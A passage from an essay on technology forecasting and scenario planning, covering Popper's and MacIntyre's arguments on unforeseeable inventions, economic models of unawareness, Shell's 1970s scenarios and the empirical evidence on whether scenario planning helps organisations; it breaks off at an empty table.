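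- automobile trailers
- petrol made from coal
- steep-flight aircraft, such as helicopters and autogyros
- tray agriculture, which grows crops in tanks of nutrient solution

Science News printed the sixth item as "synthetic fiber", but *A Peek at Tomorrow's Inventions*, a newspaper article about the report, lists synthetic rubber. Rubber makes more sense because the list already included artificial fibres.

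The hit rate is good. At least eight of the 13 technologies (62%) came into wide use: the cotton picker, air-conditioning, plastics, the photoelectric cell, cellulose fibres, synthetic rubber, television and facsimile. A generous count could also include helicopters and prefabricated houses.

Some of the predictions about effects were also good. According to the newspaper article, Ogburn's team warned that the cotton picker might send surplus workers from the South to northern and western cities, with possibly catastrophic effects on Black Americans, and suggested that air-conditioning might encourage factories to move to warmer regions. Millions of Black Southerners moved to those cities over the next three decades, although mechanisation was only one of the causes, and industry grew in the South. The team did better here than Wise's average suggests, perhaps because it reasoned from who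 did the work or where people could bear to live, much as Wells had reasoned from the speed of transport.

Critics often say that the report missed radar, jet engines, nuclear energy, antibiotics and computers, all of which were in use within about twenty years. None of the five is among the 13 inventions the report features, but that does not prove that they are missing from its other several hundred thousand words.

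Even for the list, coverage depends on which technologies a historian counts as important. If they were the eight successes and the five omissions, the committee covered 8 out of 13, or 62%. If only plastics, television and air-conditioning were as important as the five omissions, coverage falls to 3 out of 8, or 38%. Both lists are defensible. This is probably one reason researchers measure hit rates instead. The forecaster supplies the predictions for a hit rate, but measuring coverage requires someone to decide which technologies mattered, and that person can easily choose them to suit a conclusion.

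Some of the five omissions were also easier to foresee than others. Radar, the jet engine and penicillin all existed by 1937 but were still marginal. Britain was already building radar stations along its coast that year, though secrecy would have kept the committee from learning much about radar. Frank Whittle, an English engineer, ran his first jet engine that April. Alexander Fleming had described penicillin in a 1929 paper that anyone could have read in a medical library, but nobody had yet turned penicillin into a medicine.

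In 1937, the main component of the electronic computer, the electron tube, existed but had not yet been built into a computer. A newspaper article that year called the tube the greatest invention of the century and listed mathematical calculation among the possible uses of its best-known form, the photoelectric cell. But writers at the time were thinking mostly of machines that opened doors for waitresses and removed defective cans from a conveyor belt. Eight years later, engineers in Philadelphia completed ENIAC, an electronic computer with almost 18,000 tubes.

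The committee's research may have encouraged it to overlook inventions at such an early stage. It studied 19 inventions introduced between 1888 and 1913 that had been voted the most useful. On average, 24 years passed between the first working model or patent and the first practical use, 14 more before commercial success, and another 12 before important use, or 50 years in all. A jet engine first ran in 1937, jet fighters were flying in combat by 1944, and jet airliners were carrying passengers by 1952, but the 50-year average would have put the engine's important use around 1987. The average was a reasonable guide to peacetime inventions, but during the Second World War governments would pay almost anything for a faster aircraft or a drug that stopped infections.

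Only nuclear energy depended on something nobody yet knew. Physicists had long understood that atoms contained enormous energy, but they disagreed about whether anyone would ever release it. According to Time, Albert Einstein said in 1932 that there was "not the slightest indication" that it would ever be obtainable. In December 1938, about a year and a half after the committee published its report, the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found the evidence for nuclear fission, the splitting of the atom that made atomic power possible. The committee could have included atomic power as a possibility, as novelists already had, but could not have described how it would work.

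## Whether an invention can be foreseen before it is made

The American committee of 1937 could not have described nuclear fission, because nobody found the evidence for it until the end of 1938. Premise 3 of the critics' argument generalises from cases like this to the claim that no better method can bring in what lies outside the planners' knowledge. The philosophers Karl Popper and Alasdair MacIntyre defended a similar claim on logical grounds. If they were right about every new technology, a scenario team's skill would not matter.

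### Popper on future knowledge

In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Popper attacked theories that claim to predict the course of history from its laws or trends, Marxism above all. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, examines the summary that Popper gave in his preface. The part that matters for scenario planning has three steps:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
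2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Nobody can therefore predict the future course of history.

The first step is hard to dispute. McDonough mentions antibiotics and Thomas Malthus, who predicted mass starvation because he could not know how much farming would improve.

Popper found the second step convincing in itself. If knowledge grows, we cannot know today what we will discover only tomorrow, because knowing it would mean we had already discovered it. He admitted that this was not a logical proof. According to the blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?*, he said he had a separate proof that no scientist or calculating machine can use scientific methods to predict its own future results.

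Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that the second step is true only by definition. Popper takes "future knowledge" to mean knowledge that people will have later and do not have now, so of course we have none of it. The article compares this with a professor who tells his students that they will get some exam questions wrong because nobody can know an answer they don't know. His reason is true, but it does not show that the exam contains any questions whose answers they don't know. The objection is logically sound, but it gives planners little reassurance because the article also accepts that past discoveries often surprised everyone and that future ones probably will too.

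People can predict a discovery without stating its content. For example, someone could predict that physicists will find a way to release the energy in atoms without knowing that a neutron can split a uranium nucleus. Popper's reasoning applies only to predictions that state the discovery itself. Mises Wire mentions people at the beginning of the twentieth century who predicted television without knowing how to build one.

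Popper also wrote that he had refuted the prediction of historical developments only to the extent that the growth of knowledge might influence them. Economists could still predict that certain developments would take place under certain conditions. Much of a scenario has this conditional form. H. G. Wells did not need to know how engineers would improve the motor car to work out where people might live if they could travel at 30 miles an hour.

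### MacIntyre on the wheel

MacIntyre applied Popper's idea to inventions in *After Virtue* (1981), using an example he credited to Popper. Someone in the Old Stone Age predicts that the wheel will be invented within ten years. When a companion asks what a wheel is, the forecaster describes a rim, spokes and a hub, and then realizes that the prediction has failed because describing the wheel has already invented it.

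The reasoning behind the story runs as follows:

1. To predict an invention, a person has to say what it is.
2. To say what a radically new invention is, a person has to work out the concept of it.
3. Working out the concept amounts to inventing the thing.
4. Nobody can therefore predict a radically new invention before someone has invented it.

The first premise is too strong, because people can identify an invention by its function. The Stone Age forecaster could have predicted that one person would some day move a load that then took ten. The third premise is doubtful for any invention that is harder to build than to describe. An engineer at Bell Laboratories described a cellular telephone network in 1947, but the first commercial one in the United States did not open until 1983.

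MacIntyre restricted his claim to radically new concepts because flying machines, which many people imagined before they were built, were an obvious counterexample. He argued that anyone who knew about birds and machines could combine the two ideas, so the concept was new but not radically new. By that standard, neither the motor car, which combined a carriage with an engine, nor the smartphone was radically new. His argument therefore does not apply to these two examples, which are his critics' favourites.

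MacIntyre also said that he was concerned with rationally grounded prediction, so he did not count Jules Verne as having predicted the submarine, though Verne may have foretold it. A forecaster needs reasons for thinking that an event will happen, but the distinction matters much less to a scenario team, which only has to describe something that might happen and could have used Verne's submarine. The Stone Age conversation would even count as a success in a scenario workshop, because it adds the wheel to the list of possibilities.

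MacIntyre also argued from mathematics. Alonzo Church proved that no mechanical procedure can decide, for every formula in a system rich enough to express arithmetic, whether the formula has a proof. MacIntyre concluded that no computer program could predict which formulas mathematicians would prove in the next ten years, and that nobody could have predicted the work on computers that depended on Alan Turing's results of the 1930s. But Church's proof rules out only a procedure that gets every formula right, and MacIntyre's program would need to pick out only some formulas.

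*Secular Stories Part 3*, in The North American Anglican, summarises MacIntyre's four sources of unpredictability: radical invention, choices people have yet to make, rivals' attempts to mislead one another, and accidents. The last three have more to do with how far a technology spreads than with whether anyone can imagine it. A telephone company in 1981 could not have known what regulators and competitors would decide, but it could have written a scenario for each possible decision.

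### What the arguments rule out

The effect of these arguments depends on how far the technology lay outside the planners' experience.

| Technology | What a planner could have described | What nobody could yet have described |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal: the motor car in 1895 | The machine, a city full of them, and the effects of cheap, fast travel | Later inventions that would make cars cheap |
| Uncombined: the smartphone in 2000 | A hand-held device connected to the internet | Most of the programs that other people would write for it |
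| Undiscovered: atomic power in 1937 | A machine that released the energy in atoms | Fission, and therefore the fuel and the particular hazards |

New knowledge mattered in all three cases, but they differ in how much a planner could say without it. A planner could suppose that a car costs less than a horse without knowing how to make one that cheaply. A tramway company could have tested its plans against that future in 1895.

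Leaving out the mechanism was more serious for atomic power. In 1937, a government that imagined unlimited energy would not have known to look for uranium or prepare for radioactive waste. It could have asked what cheap energy would do to coal towns, but its answers would have been wrong if atomic energy turned out expensive.

A technology is hardest to foresee when both its principle and its function are unfamiliar. A surgeon in 1890 may have wished to see a broken bone without cutting into the leg, but nothing known in physics suggested this was possible until Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays in 1895. Premise 3 is strongest for technologies like this, which a scenario team could have included only as fiction.

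For the other technologies, the premise depends on an ambiguity in the phrase "the planners' knowledge". Popper and MacIntyre wrote about what nobody knows yet, while the critics usually object to what a particular group of planners does not know or has not thought of. A better method can help with the gaps in a group's knowledge, because people outside the group may already know what it is missing.

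### A formal account of not having thought of something

Economists call this condition unawareness. Schipper (2014), in *Unawareness*, distinguishes it from risk and ambiguity. Under risk, a person can list the relevant possibilities and give each a probability. Under ambiguity, the person can list them but struggles to assign probabilities. Under unawareness, the list is incomplete. The hypothetical tramway committee of 1895 would face risk if it knew how often city councils bought private tramways, ambiguity if it knew only that the council might buy, and unawareness if it had never thought of motor cars.

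Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, use an example from the economist Oliver Hart, who was having a house built and did not foresee that city regulations would forbid the driveway he wanted. Such a person does not know that the regulations forbid it, but it would be absurd to say he knows that he doesn't know, since he has never thought about the regulations.

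Economists usually represent knowledge with a state space, a set Ω of all the ways the world might be. An event E, such as "motor cars become common", is the set of states in which it is true. K(E) is the set of states in which the planner knows E, U(E) is the set in which she is unaware of E, ¬ means "not", and ∅ is the empty set. Dekel and colleagues proposed three conditions for U, to which they added a usual assumption about knowledge:

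- Plausibility: if she is unaware of E, she does not know E, and she does not know that she does not know it. In symbols, U(E) ⊆ ¬K(E) ∩ ¬K(¬K(E)).
- KU introspection: she never knows that she is unaware of E in particular, so K(U(E)) = ∅.
- AU introspection: if she is unaware of E, she is unaware of being unaware of it, so U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)).
- Necessitation: she knows anything that is true in every state, so K(Ω) = Ω.

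Each condition seems reasonable, but together they leave no room for unawareness. Schipper gives the proof in one line:

U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)) ⊆ ¬K(¬K(U(E))) = ¬K(Ω) = ∅

Suppose the planner is unaware of motor cars. By AU introspection, she is also unaware of her unawareness. Plausibility then implies that she does not know that she does not know about her unawareness. But by KU introspection, she does not know about it in any state. By necessitation, she knows whatever is true in every state, so she does know that she does not know about it. This is a contradiction unless U(E) is empty, which means that she is never unaware of anything.

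Dekel and colleagues also show the problem in a particular model. Dr Watson, Sherlock Holmes's companion, is in a house where the dog barks if there is a human intruder and the cat howls if the intruder is a dog. When neither animal makes a sound, he could infer that there is no intruder, but he doesn't, and still considers all three possibilities open. He does not know that there is a human intruder, and he does not know that he doesn't know it, so he seems unaware of the possibility. But the model also implies that he is aware of exactly which possibility he is unaware of, so a planner in his position could add it to the list.

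The intuition behind the theorem is that a person who is unaware of some possibility cannot fully understand the state space, while the usual models assume that she does. A scenario matrix has the same limitation. However carefully the team examines the four cells, it cannot learn from them that the list of factors behind them was incomplete.

Economists and philosophers have since disputed how much the theorem rules out. *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness* (Fritz and Lederman, 2016) accepts the proof but points out that it requires the conditions to hold in every state, including states that the modeller adds only to describe what a person believes. The paper gives a three-state model in which the conditions hold in the real state and the person is still unaware of something. *A partial-state space model of unawareness* (Holliday, 2024) avoids the result by slightly weakening one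 condition, and *Revisiting the state-space model of unawareness* (Rathke, 2024) avoids it by defining knowledge differently. The theorem is about how to represent unawareness, and it does not imply that an unaware planner must remain unaware.

Fritz and Lederman also distinguish two kinds of unawareness, which matters for premise 3. The first is not attending to something. In Arthur Conan Doyle's story, Inspector Gregory did not think about the dog's silence until Holmes mentioned it, although he could easily have done so. The second is lacking the concepts needed to think about something, as someone who had never heard of computers could not wonder whether their prices were falling. A committee that forgot about motor cars in 1895 was in Gregory's position, and one remark would have corrected it, but nobody in 1937 could have made a similar remark about fission.

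### Changing beliefs when a new possibility appears

Ordinary probability theory has no procedure for adding an overlooked possibility. Forecasters usually revise their beliefs with Bayes' rule, which multiplies the earlier probability of a hypothesis by a factor that depends on the new evidence, so a probability of zero stays zero whatever the evidence. Derbyshire and Giovannetti's *Understanding the failure to understand New Product Development failures* argues that radically new products create this problem because they introduce states of the world to which nobody had given any probability. One of its examples is the iPhone, which permanently changed the market that Nokia had dominated.

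The example is less clear than they suggest, because IBM had sold a touch-screen phone in 1994. Nokia's managers could have given such a product a low probability instead of none, and Bayes' rule would then have worked. Unlike the critics, Derbyshire and Giovannetti recommend scenario planning for new products, because scenarios rely on plausibility and do not require a complete list of outcomes with probabilities.

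Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for growing awareness in *"Reverse Bayesianism"* (2013). When people notice a new possibility, they take probability away from the old ones in proportion, so that the old ones keep the same likelihood relative to each other. Suppose the tramway committee considers two futures, one in which the city buys the company, with a probability of 0.6, and one in which it does not, with 0.4. It then notices a third, in which motor cars replace the trams, and gives it 0.3. The remaining 0.7 goes to the old futures:

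- the city buys the company: 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42
- the company stays private: 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28

The first was 1.5 times as likely as the second before the change (0.6 ÷ 0.4), and it still is (0.42 ÷ 0.28).

The rule fits cases where the new possibility does not affect the choice between the old ones. If thinking of motor cars also made the city less eager to own tramways, the ratio should fall, and the rule would not fit. The rule does not supply the idea of the motor car or the 0.3, which the committee has to estimate.

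### Combining known parts

Planners have several methods for getting such ideas. Fritz Zwicky, a Swiss astronomer at Caltech, developed morphological analysis in the 1940s and used it to search for new kinds of jet engine. The team divides a problem into dimensions, lists the options for each, and considers every combination, including those that nobody has built. A grid for a personal vehicle in 1890 might look like this:

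| Dimension | Options |
|---|---|
| Power | horse, the traveller's legs, steam, electric battery, petrol engine |
| Route | rails, ordinary road, air |
| Driver | an employee, the traveller |
| Access | timetabled service, hire, private ownership |

The grid has 5 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 90 combinations. Some were familiar, such as the horse-drawn cab (horse, road, employee, hire) and the bicycle (legs, road, traveller, ownership). Another is the private motor car (petrol, road, traveller, ownership), and an airborne combination gives the personal airship that John Ingalls predicted two years later. A team working through the grid would have had to consider the car at least briefly, which an unstructured discussion would not have guaranteed.

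The team would then remove the combinations it thought impossible. Horses cannot fly, so it could delete the six combinations that had them flying and keep 84. But if it decided that no private person would keep a dangerous, smelly petrol engine, it would delete another six, including the car. A team using morphological analysis can therefore make the same mistake as one using a scenario matrix, and treat a present inconvenience as an impossibility.

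Hindsight also makes the grid look better than it is. A team in 1890 might have listed compressed air but left out petrol, in which case no combination would have produced the car that prevailed. The method suits inventions that combine known parts in a new way, but it cannot supply an option based on an unknown principle. Zwicky's own use of it is weak evidence that it works for others, because he was an exceptionally inventive scientist searching a field he knew well.

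The National Academies' *Existing Technology Forecasting Methodologies* describes a different technique under the same heading. TRIZ, a Russian acronym for the "inventor's problem-solving theory", assumes that technologies develop in regular ways, such as giving more benefit for their cost and joining with others into larger systems. An analyst studies how mature a technology is, applies these regularities to it and identifies the engineering problems that must be solved for it to develop further. An analyst in 2000 could have used the second regularity to ask what larger system might absorb the mobile phone. But the chapter illustrates the technique with changes that had already happened, such as the spread of satellite navigation from the armed forces to consumers, so its examples cannot show how often the regularities would have misled a forecaster.

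### Wild cards and scenarios without axes

A wild card is an event that planners consider improbable but that would have a large effect. Planners list several, add one at a time to a finished scenario, and work out how each would affect their plans. The tramway committee could take its scenario of steady electrification and add a motor vehicle that a clerk could afford. Since the committee has already labelled the event improbable, its members can discuss it without first having to argue that it is likely.

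A planner can call an event improbable only after thinking of it, so wild cards keep ideas that the ranking would otherwise have eliminated, but they do not help with ideas that no one thought of. A team may also list no new technologies at all, as the National Intelligence Council did in 2000.

Another remedy is to build scenarios from a sample of trends without first choosing two axes. Participants take a few trends, write down how they might affect one another, follow the consequences, and group similar stories. The European Environment Agency expects this to let in combinations that would look illogical on a pair of axes, addressing the problem Postma and Liebl identified. It also expects participants to re-examine claims of inconsistency, since a claim that seems obvious to one person may not convince a larger group.

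The tramway committee might start with the bicycle craze, asphalt streets and lighter engines. Cyclists were already asking for smoother roads, so a member could write a story in which motorists join in that demand and the streets improve after cars arrive. The committee had ruled out that order of events when it used axes to build its scenarios.

The agency does not report any test comparing scenarios built without axes with the usual kind. The closest evidence is van Notten's finding that nearly all the studies with a discontinuity relied on group discussion. The finding is evidence for using discussion rather than formal models, but it does not show that dropping the axes helps, because teams that use axes also work by discussion.

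### Other people's knowledge

The simplest way to fill a gap in a team's knowledge is to invite someone who doesn't have the same gap. One of Schipper's examples shows how this could work. An investor wants to buy a firm worth $100 a share from its owner. The owner knows that a lawsuit might reduce this value by $20 but has never thought of an innovation that might add $20. The investor has thought of the innovation but not the lawsuit.

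The owner therefore considers two futures, with the firm worth $80 or $100, and the buyer considers two others, with it worth $100 or $120. If they planned together, they would consider four: $80 with only the lawsuit, $120 with only the innovation, and $100 with both or neither. Each would then be considering futures they had missed before, without either of them having discovered anything.

Planners do not know which subject they are missing, so they cannot choose such a partner by looking for an expert on it. They can only invite people whose experience differs from their own. The National Academies' chapter similarly recommends experts from a range of disciplines and cultures, and notes that some of the best may not have well-advertised credentials.

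Getting outsiders to contribute is also difficult, since a forceful member can dominate a discussion and groups tend to conform. RAND developed the Delphi method to reduce these pressures. Experts answer a questionnaire anonymously and give their reasons, the organisers send everyone a summary, and the experts may revise their answers over several rounds. In its 1964 study, RAND asked experts to list scientific breakthroughs they considered urgently needed and feasible within 50 years. This is a practical way to collect desired functions before anyone knows the mechanisms that could provide them.

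Delphi also has a drawback for scenario planning, because it is meant to make experts' answers converge, and some researchers think this suppresses valuable information. A forecaster may want the median answer, but a scenario team should probably keep the unusual ones too. If 19 experts in 1895 had written about electric trams and one had written about petrol cars, the answer about cars would have been the most useful.

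The historical evidence on outsiders is limited. Wise found that specialists were no more accurate in their own subjects, so planners have little reason to exclude people from other fields. But he measured whether predictions came true, not whether a mixed group thinks of more technologies.

### Weak signals and continuous forecasting

Planners can also watch for early signs of a technology and act before they understand them. The management scholar Igor Ansoff proposed this in *Managing Strategic Surprise by Response to Weak Signals* (1975). He described a firm's knowledge of a threat or opportunity as developing in stages. At first managers sense only that something is coming. Later they learn where it is coming from, then what it is like, then how they could respond, and finally what their response would achieve. Conventional planning requires knowledge from the later stages. Ansoff advised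 managers to match their response to what they knew, beginning with steps that kept their options open.

Charles Foster's remark in 1892 about electric carriages would have been a very weak signal to the tramway company. It might have justified asking an engineer to report on motor vehicles once a year. By 1899 newspapers were printing prices and the size of orders, and the company could have afforded to try a few motor buses without knowing which engine would become standard.

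The example of Craig McCaw, who applied for cellular licences while the market was small and licences were cheap, may make this approach look more reliable than it is, because people seldom write about investors who acted on weak signals and failed. Anyone who looks back from a successful technology will find early signs of it, but the newspapers that carried those signs also carried signs of airships and moving pavements, neither of which became widespread.

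In *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010), the US National Research Council proposed a permanent system for forecasting such technologies. The system would collect ideas and data from many kinds of contributor, identify events that might signal an approaching disruption, and revise its forecasts as evidence arrived. The report's chapter on existing methods describes Delphi surveys as well suited to such a system because organisers can repeat them at regular intervals or whenever the data change.

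Continuous forecasting has a clear advantage over a single report when a discovery comes soon after the report. If the 1937 committee had revised its list every six months, it could have added atomic power as a marginal technology in 1939, after physicists had published the new evidence but years before anyone built a bomb or a power station. The committee still would not have foreseen the discovery itself. Secrecy would have limited the benefit of revising the list, as it did for radar. The proposed design is plausible, but a fair test would need a record of what such a system had flagged and missed over a couple of decades.

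### Choosing from a longer list

All these methods add candidates, but they do not show which ones will matter. Suppose a team lists 200 possible technologies, of which four will transform its business. A fairly good screening method keeps three of those four and rejects 90% of the other 196. About 20 unimportant technologies remain, so the team has about 23 candidates, of which only three will matter.

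A team that narrows 200 candidate technologies to 23, including the three important ones, has done well. But it can form 253 pairs from those 23 to use as the axes of a scenario matrix, and only 63 of the pairs, or 25%, include at least one of the three. If the team picks a pair at random, its matrix will probably leave out all three.

Screening is hard to improve because studying successful products is misleading. Derbyshire and Giovannetti point out that most new products fail and disappear from view, so a team that studies the survivors cannot tell which of their features the failures also had. Even small changes to a familiar product are hard to judge. In the 1980s, Coca-Cola introduced an "improved" recipe and customers rejected it.

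Forecasters can also compare an invention with earlier technologies. The National Academies' chapter describes a procedure by Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong in which at least five experts list similar situations and rate how similar each is. An administrator then applies a rule fixed in advance, such as predicting the same outcome as the closest match. The fixed rule prevents people from choosing whichever comparison suits them, but the closest match can still mislead. In 1895 the obvious comparison for the motor car was the railway, which had increased the demand for horses.

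However, a scenario team can ask which of its 23 candidates would do the most damage to the plan, without having to find the most likely one. For the tramway company, a cheap door-to-door vehicle deserved more attention than a better telephone, even if the telephone was more likely to arrive.

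## Whether scenarios are useful even when they miss the technology

Even a team that screens its list well may leave out the technology that turns out to matter. Under premise 4, a scenario set with that gap fails in its purpose. Practitioners reply that critics misunderstand the purpose. Pierre Wack of Shell gave the best-known version of this reply in two magazine articles. In *Scenarios*, Wack (1985) argued that forecasts are dangerous because they are often right. Managers come to depend on them, and the forecasts fail when the business environment changes most. Wack wanted scenarios to change managers' "mental model", the picture of the world they use to make decisions, rather than to provide better forecasts.

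If the purpose of scenarios is to prepare managers for surprises, a set could leave out the decisive technology and still achieve it. Whether scenarios do prepare managers is an empirical question, and Wack's main evidence that they do was Shell's experience before the 1973 oil shock.

### Shell before the oil shock

In the late 1960s a Shell study of the year 2000 concluded that the oil market, long oversupplied, would turn in the sellers' favour. The company began experimenting with scenarios in 1971. The first of its four initial scenarios assumed no surprises. In the second, the governments of oil-producing countries tripled their tax revenue per barrel. In the third, economic growth was slow, and in the fourth, coal and nuclear energy displaced some oil. Shell's managers were used to uncertainty, since they regularly decided whether to risk millions of dollars on drilling, but Wack found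 that they could not base any decision on these scenarios.

His team then studied what each producing country wanted. Saudi Arabia had huge reserves but could not usefully spend all the revenue, so it had little reason to keep raising production. Indonesia needed money but had limited reserves. No country had both ample reserves and the ability to spend all the revenue usefully. Meanwhile, demand for imported oil was growing quickly, especially in Japan. The team concluded that producers would limit supply and prices would rise sharply.

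In September 1972 the planners presented six scenarios in two groups. The three A scenarios included a disruption of the oil supply in 1975, when a price agreement was due for renegotiation, and differed in how the world responded. In the three B scenarios there was enough energy. The planners wrote these mainly to show managers how much would have to go right for business to continue as usual. One of them, the "three miracles" scenario, required large discoveries in every oil region. Shell's exploration staff put the chance of finding enough oil in each region at 30%. If just three regions had to succeed, independently of one another, the chance would be 0.3³, or about 3%.

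The disruption came in October 1973, when Arab producers cut supplies during a war with Israel. The planners had foreseen roughly this kind of crisis but had expected it to come two years later and for a different immediate reason.

Accounts differ on how much this helped Shell. In a history of its scenarios, Shell (2013) claims that its decision makers were mentally prepared because they had already imagined the worst. A profile of Wack in the business magazine strategy+business credits scenarios with alerting Shell's directors to the 1973 crisis, the 1979 price shock, the 1986 oil market collapse and the fall of the Soviet Union. Harvard Business Review (2013) says only that the planners had envisioned the decade's turmoil "to some extent". Wack reported that, in the months after the 1972 presentation, no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were acting on what they had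 learned.

Accounts differ even on what the scenarios contained. *Strategic Planning and Organizational Flexibility in Turbulent Environments*, a comparison of Shell and the phone maker Nokia, states that one of the six scenarios from 1972 suggested a supply disruption, whereas Wack described three. The paper acknowledges drawing heavily on histories by Shell's former managers and heads of scenario planning, so it is not fully independent of the company's version. *Ghost in a Shell* (2020), an article in a business history journal, interprets the scenarios differently, arguing that oil companies turned to the future in this period to protect their interests while global capitalism was being reordered. This meant managing the expectations of worried Western consumers and relations with producing countries.

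Shell's experience is also weak evidence about new technologies, because Shell already tracked the oil price and nobody there had to imagine a new kind of thing. Wack's team had to see that the price could change far more than managers believed, and it could work this out from published reserves, import figures and the interests of known governments.

The planners were wrong about the date and the trigger, but a refinery plan that could handle the high oil prices in the A scenarios could also have handled those of 1974. The episode supports practitioners on this point.

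### Effects on people's judgment

Researchers have tested whether scenarios change how people think, but few of these tests involved experienced managers. In 1993 the management scholar Paul Schoemaker reported four experiments. According to *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014), he asked MBA students to estimate quantities related to a strategic issue of their choice, such as a company's market share, and to give a range around each estimate. After using scenarios, the students gave wider ranges. For example, a student might have widened a range from 18–22% to 14–27%.

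The wider ranges were probably an improvement, since people's ranges are usually too narrow, but Schoemaker had no control group. In 1996 Kristine Kuhn and Janet Sniezek used one and got the opposite result. They asked psychology undergraduates for forecasts, five decades ahead, of things such as world population and Chicago's murder rate. Students who had read one or more scenarios were more confident in their forecasts than those who had read none. Phadnis and colleagues suggest the results may differ because of the control group or because Schoemaker's students knew more about what they were forecasting.

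Phadnis and colleagues then ran three field studies with the kind of people who use scenarios at work. American transport agencies invited executives, officials and other experts to judge real investments, such as highways and ports, over a 30-year horizon. The experts answered a questionnaire before the workshop, spent the morning on one of three or four scenarios, and saw the others in the afternoon.

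Using several scenarios did not change the experts' overall confidence. In the second study, 198 of 285 judgments (69%) changed, but average confidence was 81% both before and after. The third study tested preferences for flexibility. The share of recommendations for the least flexible option, a commitment to specific projects, fell from 65% before the workshop to 50% afterwards. Support for a more flexible option rose from 12% to 23%.

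This shift is the best evidence for the practitioners' reply, because a flexible plan leaves room to respond to a technology that no scenario included. But these studies had no control group either, so a day of discussion without scenarios might have had the same effect. The experts also weren't accountable for their recommendations, and nobody has checked whether the more flexible choices turned out better.

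Another result supports the critics. After working with a single scenario, experts tended to change their minds in the direction it suggested. Of the judgments that changed, 63% became more favourable when the investment was useful in the scenario, and 69% became less favourable when it was wasteful. If every scenario in a set is about trams, the exercise could therefore make a committee more attached to trams and leave it less prepared for a technology missing from the scenarios than if it had skipped the exercise.

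Scenarios can also distort probability estimates. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock described experiments in which experts worked through detailed scenarios, for instance about whether Canada would break up. The probabilities they then gave to mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than 100%, which is impossible. To use invented numbers, an expert might start with a 70% chance that Canada holds together and a 30% chance that it breaks up. She then considers three vivid ways it could break up and gives each a 20% chance. This doubles her probability of a break-up to 60%, but she leaves the other figure at 70%, so the total is 130%.

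Detail makes a story seem more likely, even though each added detail makes it less likely to come true exactly as told. According to the European Environment Agency, Schoemaker suggested that scenarios use this error to offset others, such as the tendency to neglect whatever is hard to imagine. This may be reasonable for a team that wants to take an unfamiliar technology seriously, but it is a bad approach if the team also wants to know how likely the technology is. Tetlock found that open-minded experts, though generally better forecasters, were more prone to the error than experts committed to one big idea.

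### Whether organisations do better

Changing managers' minds is of little use unless their organisations benefit. In 2001 Phelps, Chan and Kapsalis compared British companies that used scenarios with companies that did not. Of the 28 water companies, 22 responded to their survey, and only five of those did not use scenarios. Those that used scenarios had higher returns on capital but worse customer service, and the results were only weakly significant. The researchers also identified 104 scenario users among about 2,000 information technology consultancies. They surveyed 50 users and 50 non-users, and the users had higher profits and returns on capital.

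These correlations may not mean that scenarios improved performance. Phadnis and colleagues point out that stronger firms may be more likely to take up scenario planning. The European Environment Agency notes that the consultancies using scenarios also reported better internal efficiency, which surprised the researchers because scenarios concern conditions outside the firm. This result would be less surprising if well-run firms used more planning tools of every kind.

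In the agency's 2009 review, researchers at RAND called this the only empirical study they had found that measured the effect on an organisation's performance. Overall, they found "little compelling evidence" for the large claims people often make about the benefits of scenarios. Although one of the researchers, Robert Lempert, has developed a rival method, they thought the theoretical case for scenarios was credible and noted that the few existing evaluations were mostly favourable.

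More recent research has not changed the picture much. Chermack, Lindsey and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Scenario Planning on Perceptions of Organizational Agility*, questioned participants in four organisations before and after about four months of scenario work and found no significant change in how agile they thought their organisation was. Frith and Tapinos (2020), in *Opening the 'black box' of scenario planning through realist synthesis*, concluded that practitioners had plenty of evidence from experience, but academic evidence on how scenarios produce their effects was "notably lacking". A literature review, *Scenario Planning as Organizational Intervention*, could not combine results statistically because there were almost no large studies.

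In their 2026 overview, Chermack and colleagues describe the advantages of scenario planning as proven, but one of the new studies they introduce is discouraging. Wade and co-authors examined the climate scenarios in the public reports of 24 large Australian companies. Most companies gave little detail about how they built the scenarios or used them in their strategy, and only some had clearly changed their investments or business models. Many treated the exercise as "box-ticking". Public reports may leave out confidential decisions, but the study suggests that a company can produce scenarios without anyone changing their mind.

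Managers can also fail to act on a threat they already know about. *Scenario planning interventions in organizations* (Wright, van der Heijden and colleagues, 2008) re-examines an unsuccessful exercise at a corporation it calls Beta Co. Before the exercise, researchers interviewed the nine senior managers. One said new technology could kill the company's main product by 2005, 2010 or 2015. The managers agreed that the company needed other sources of income but doubted that they could succeed in an unfamiliar market. They said that the decision belonged to the board, that there was still plenty of time, or that the existing product might yet do well.

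Wright and colleagues argue that scenarios can make this kind of avoidance worse. If the scenarios show that the current strategy will fail but the exercise does not produce a better one, managers protect themselves by playing down the threat. This explanation is plausible, but it relies on interpreting interviews at one company and comparing that company with one other, where an exercise succeeded.

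Nokia is a larger example of the same problem. According to the study comparing it with Shell, Nokia's work on the future in the 2000s focused heavily on the merging of mobile phones with games, music, cameras and the internet. Nokia relied more on scanning for new developments and on technology roadmaps than on scenarios, but it did not overlook the change that ended its dominance. Anticipating a technology is therefore not enough to succeed. Premise 4 also requires that anticipating it be necessary, but planners who prepare for a technology's effects do not need to identify the technology itself.

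### Planning by effects

Planning by effects means testing a plan against a change in something the organisation depends on, such as a halving of demand, whatever the cause. James Derbyshire and George Wright proposed such a method in *Preparing for the Future* (2014) as a complement to conventional scenarios. They argued that those scenarios depend on chains of cause and effect, which limits planners to outcomes they can explain in advance. With their method, planners set causes aside and assess how much the organisation would lose or gain from a large change. Derbyshire and Wright borrowed from Nassim Taleb, who calls something "antifragile" if it benefits from shocks.

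This approach would have helped the tramway committee that rejected a future full of cars because the streets were too poor. The committee would only have had to accept that passengers might stop taking the tram, even without a believable story about cars.

In an invented example, a tram company in 1900 is considering extending its network. It can build the whole extension now for £500,000, or build it in five stages, starting with one that costs £100,000 and continuing only if there are enough passengers. Building in stages costs more in total and delays some of the income. The table shows the company's gain or loss by 1920, compared with building nothing, in thousands of pounds.

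| | Demand doubles | Demand stays level | Demand halves |
|---|---|---|---|
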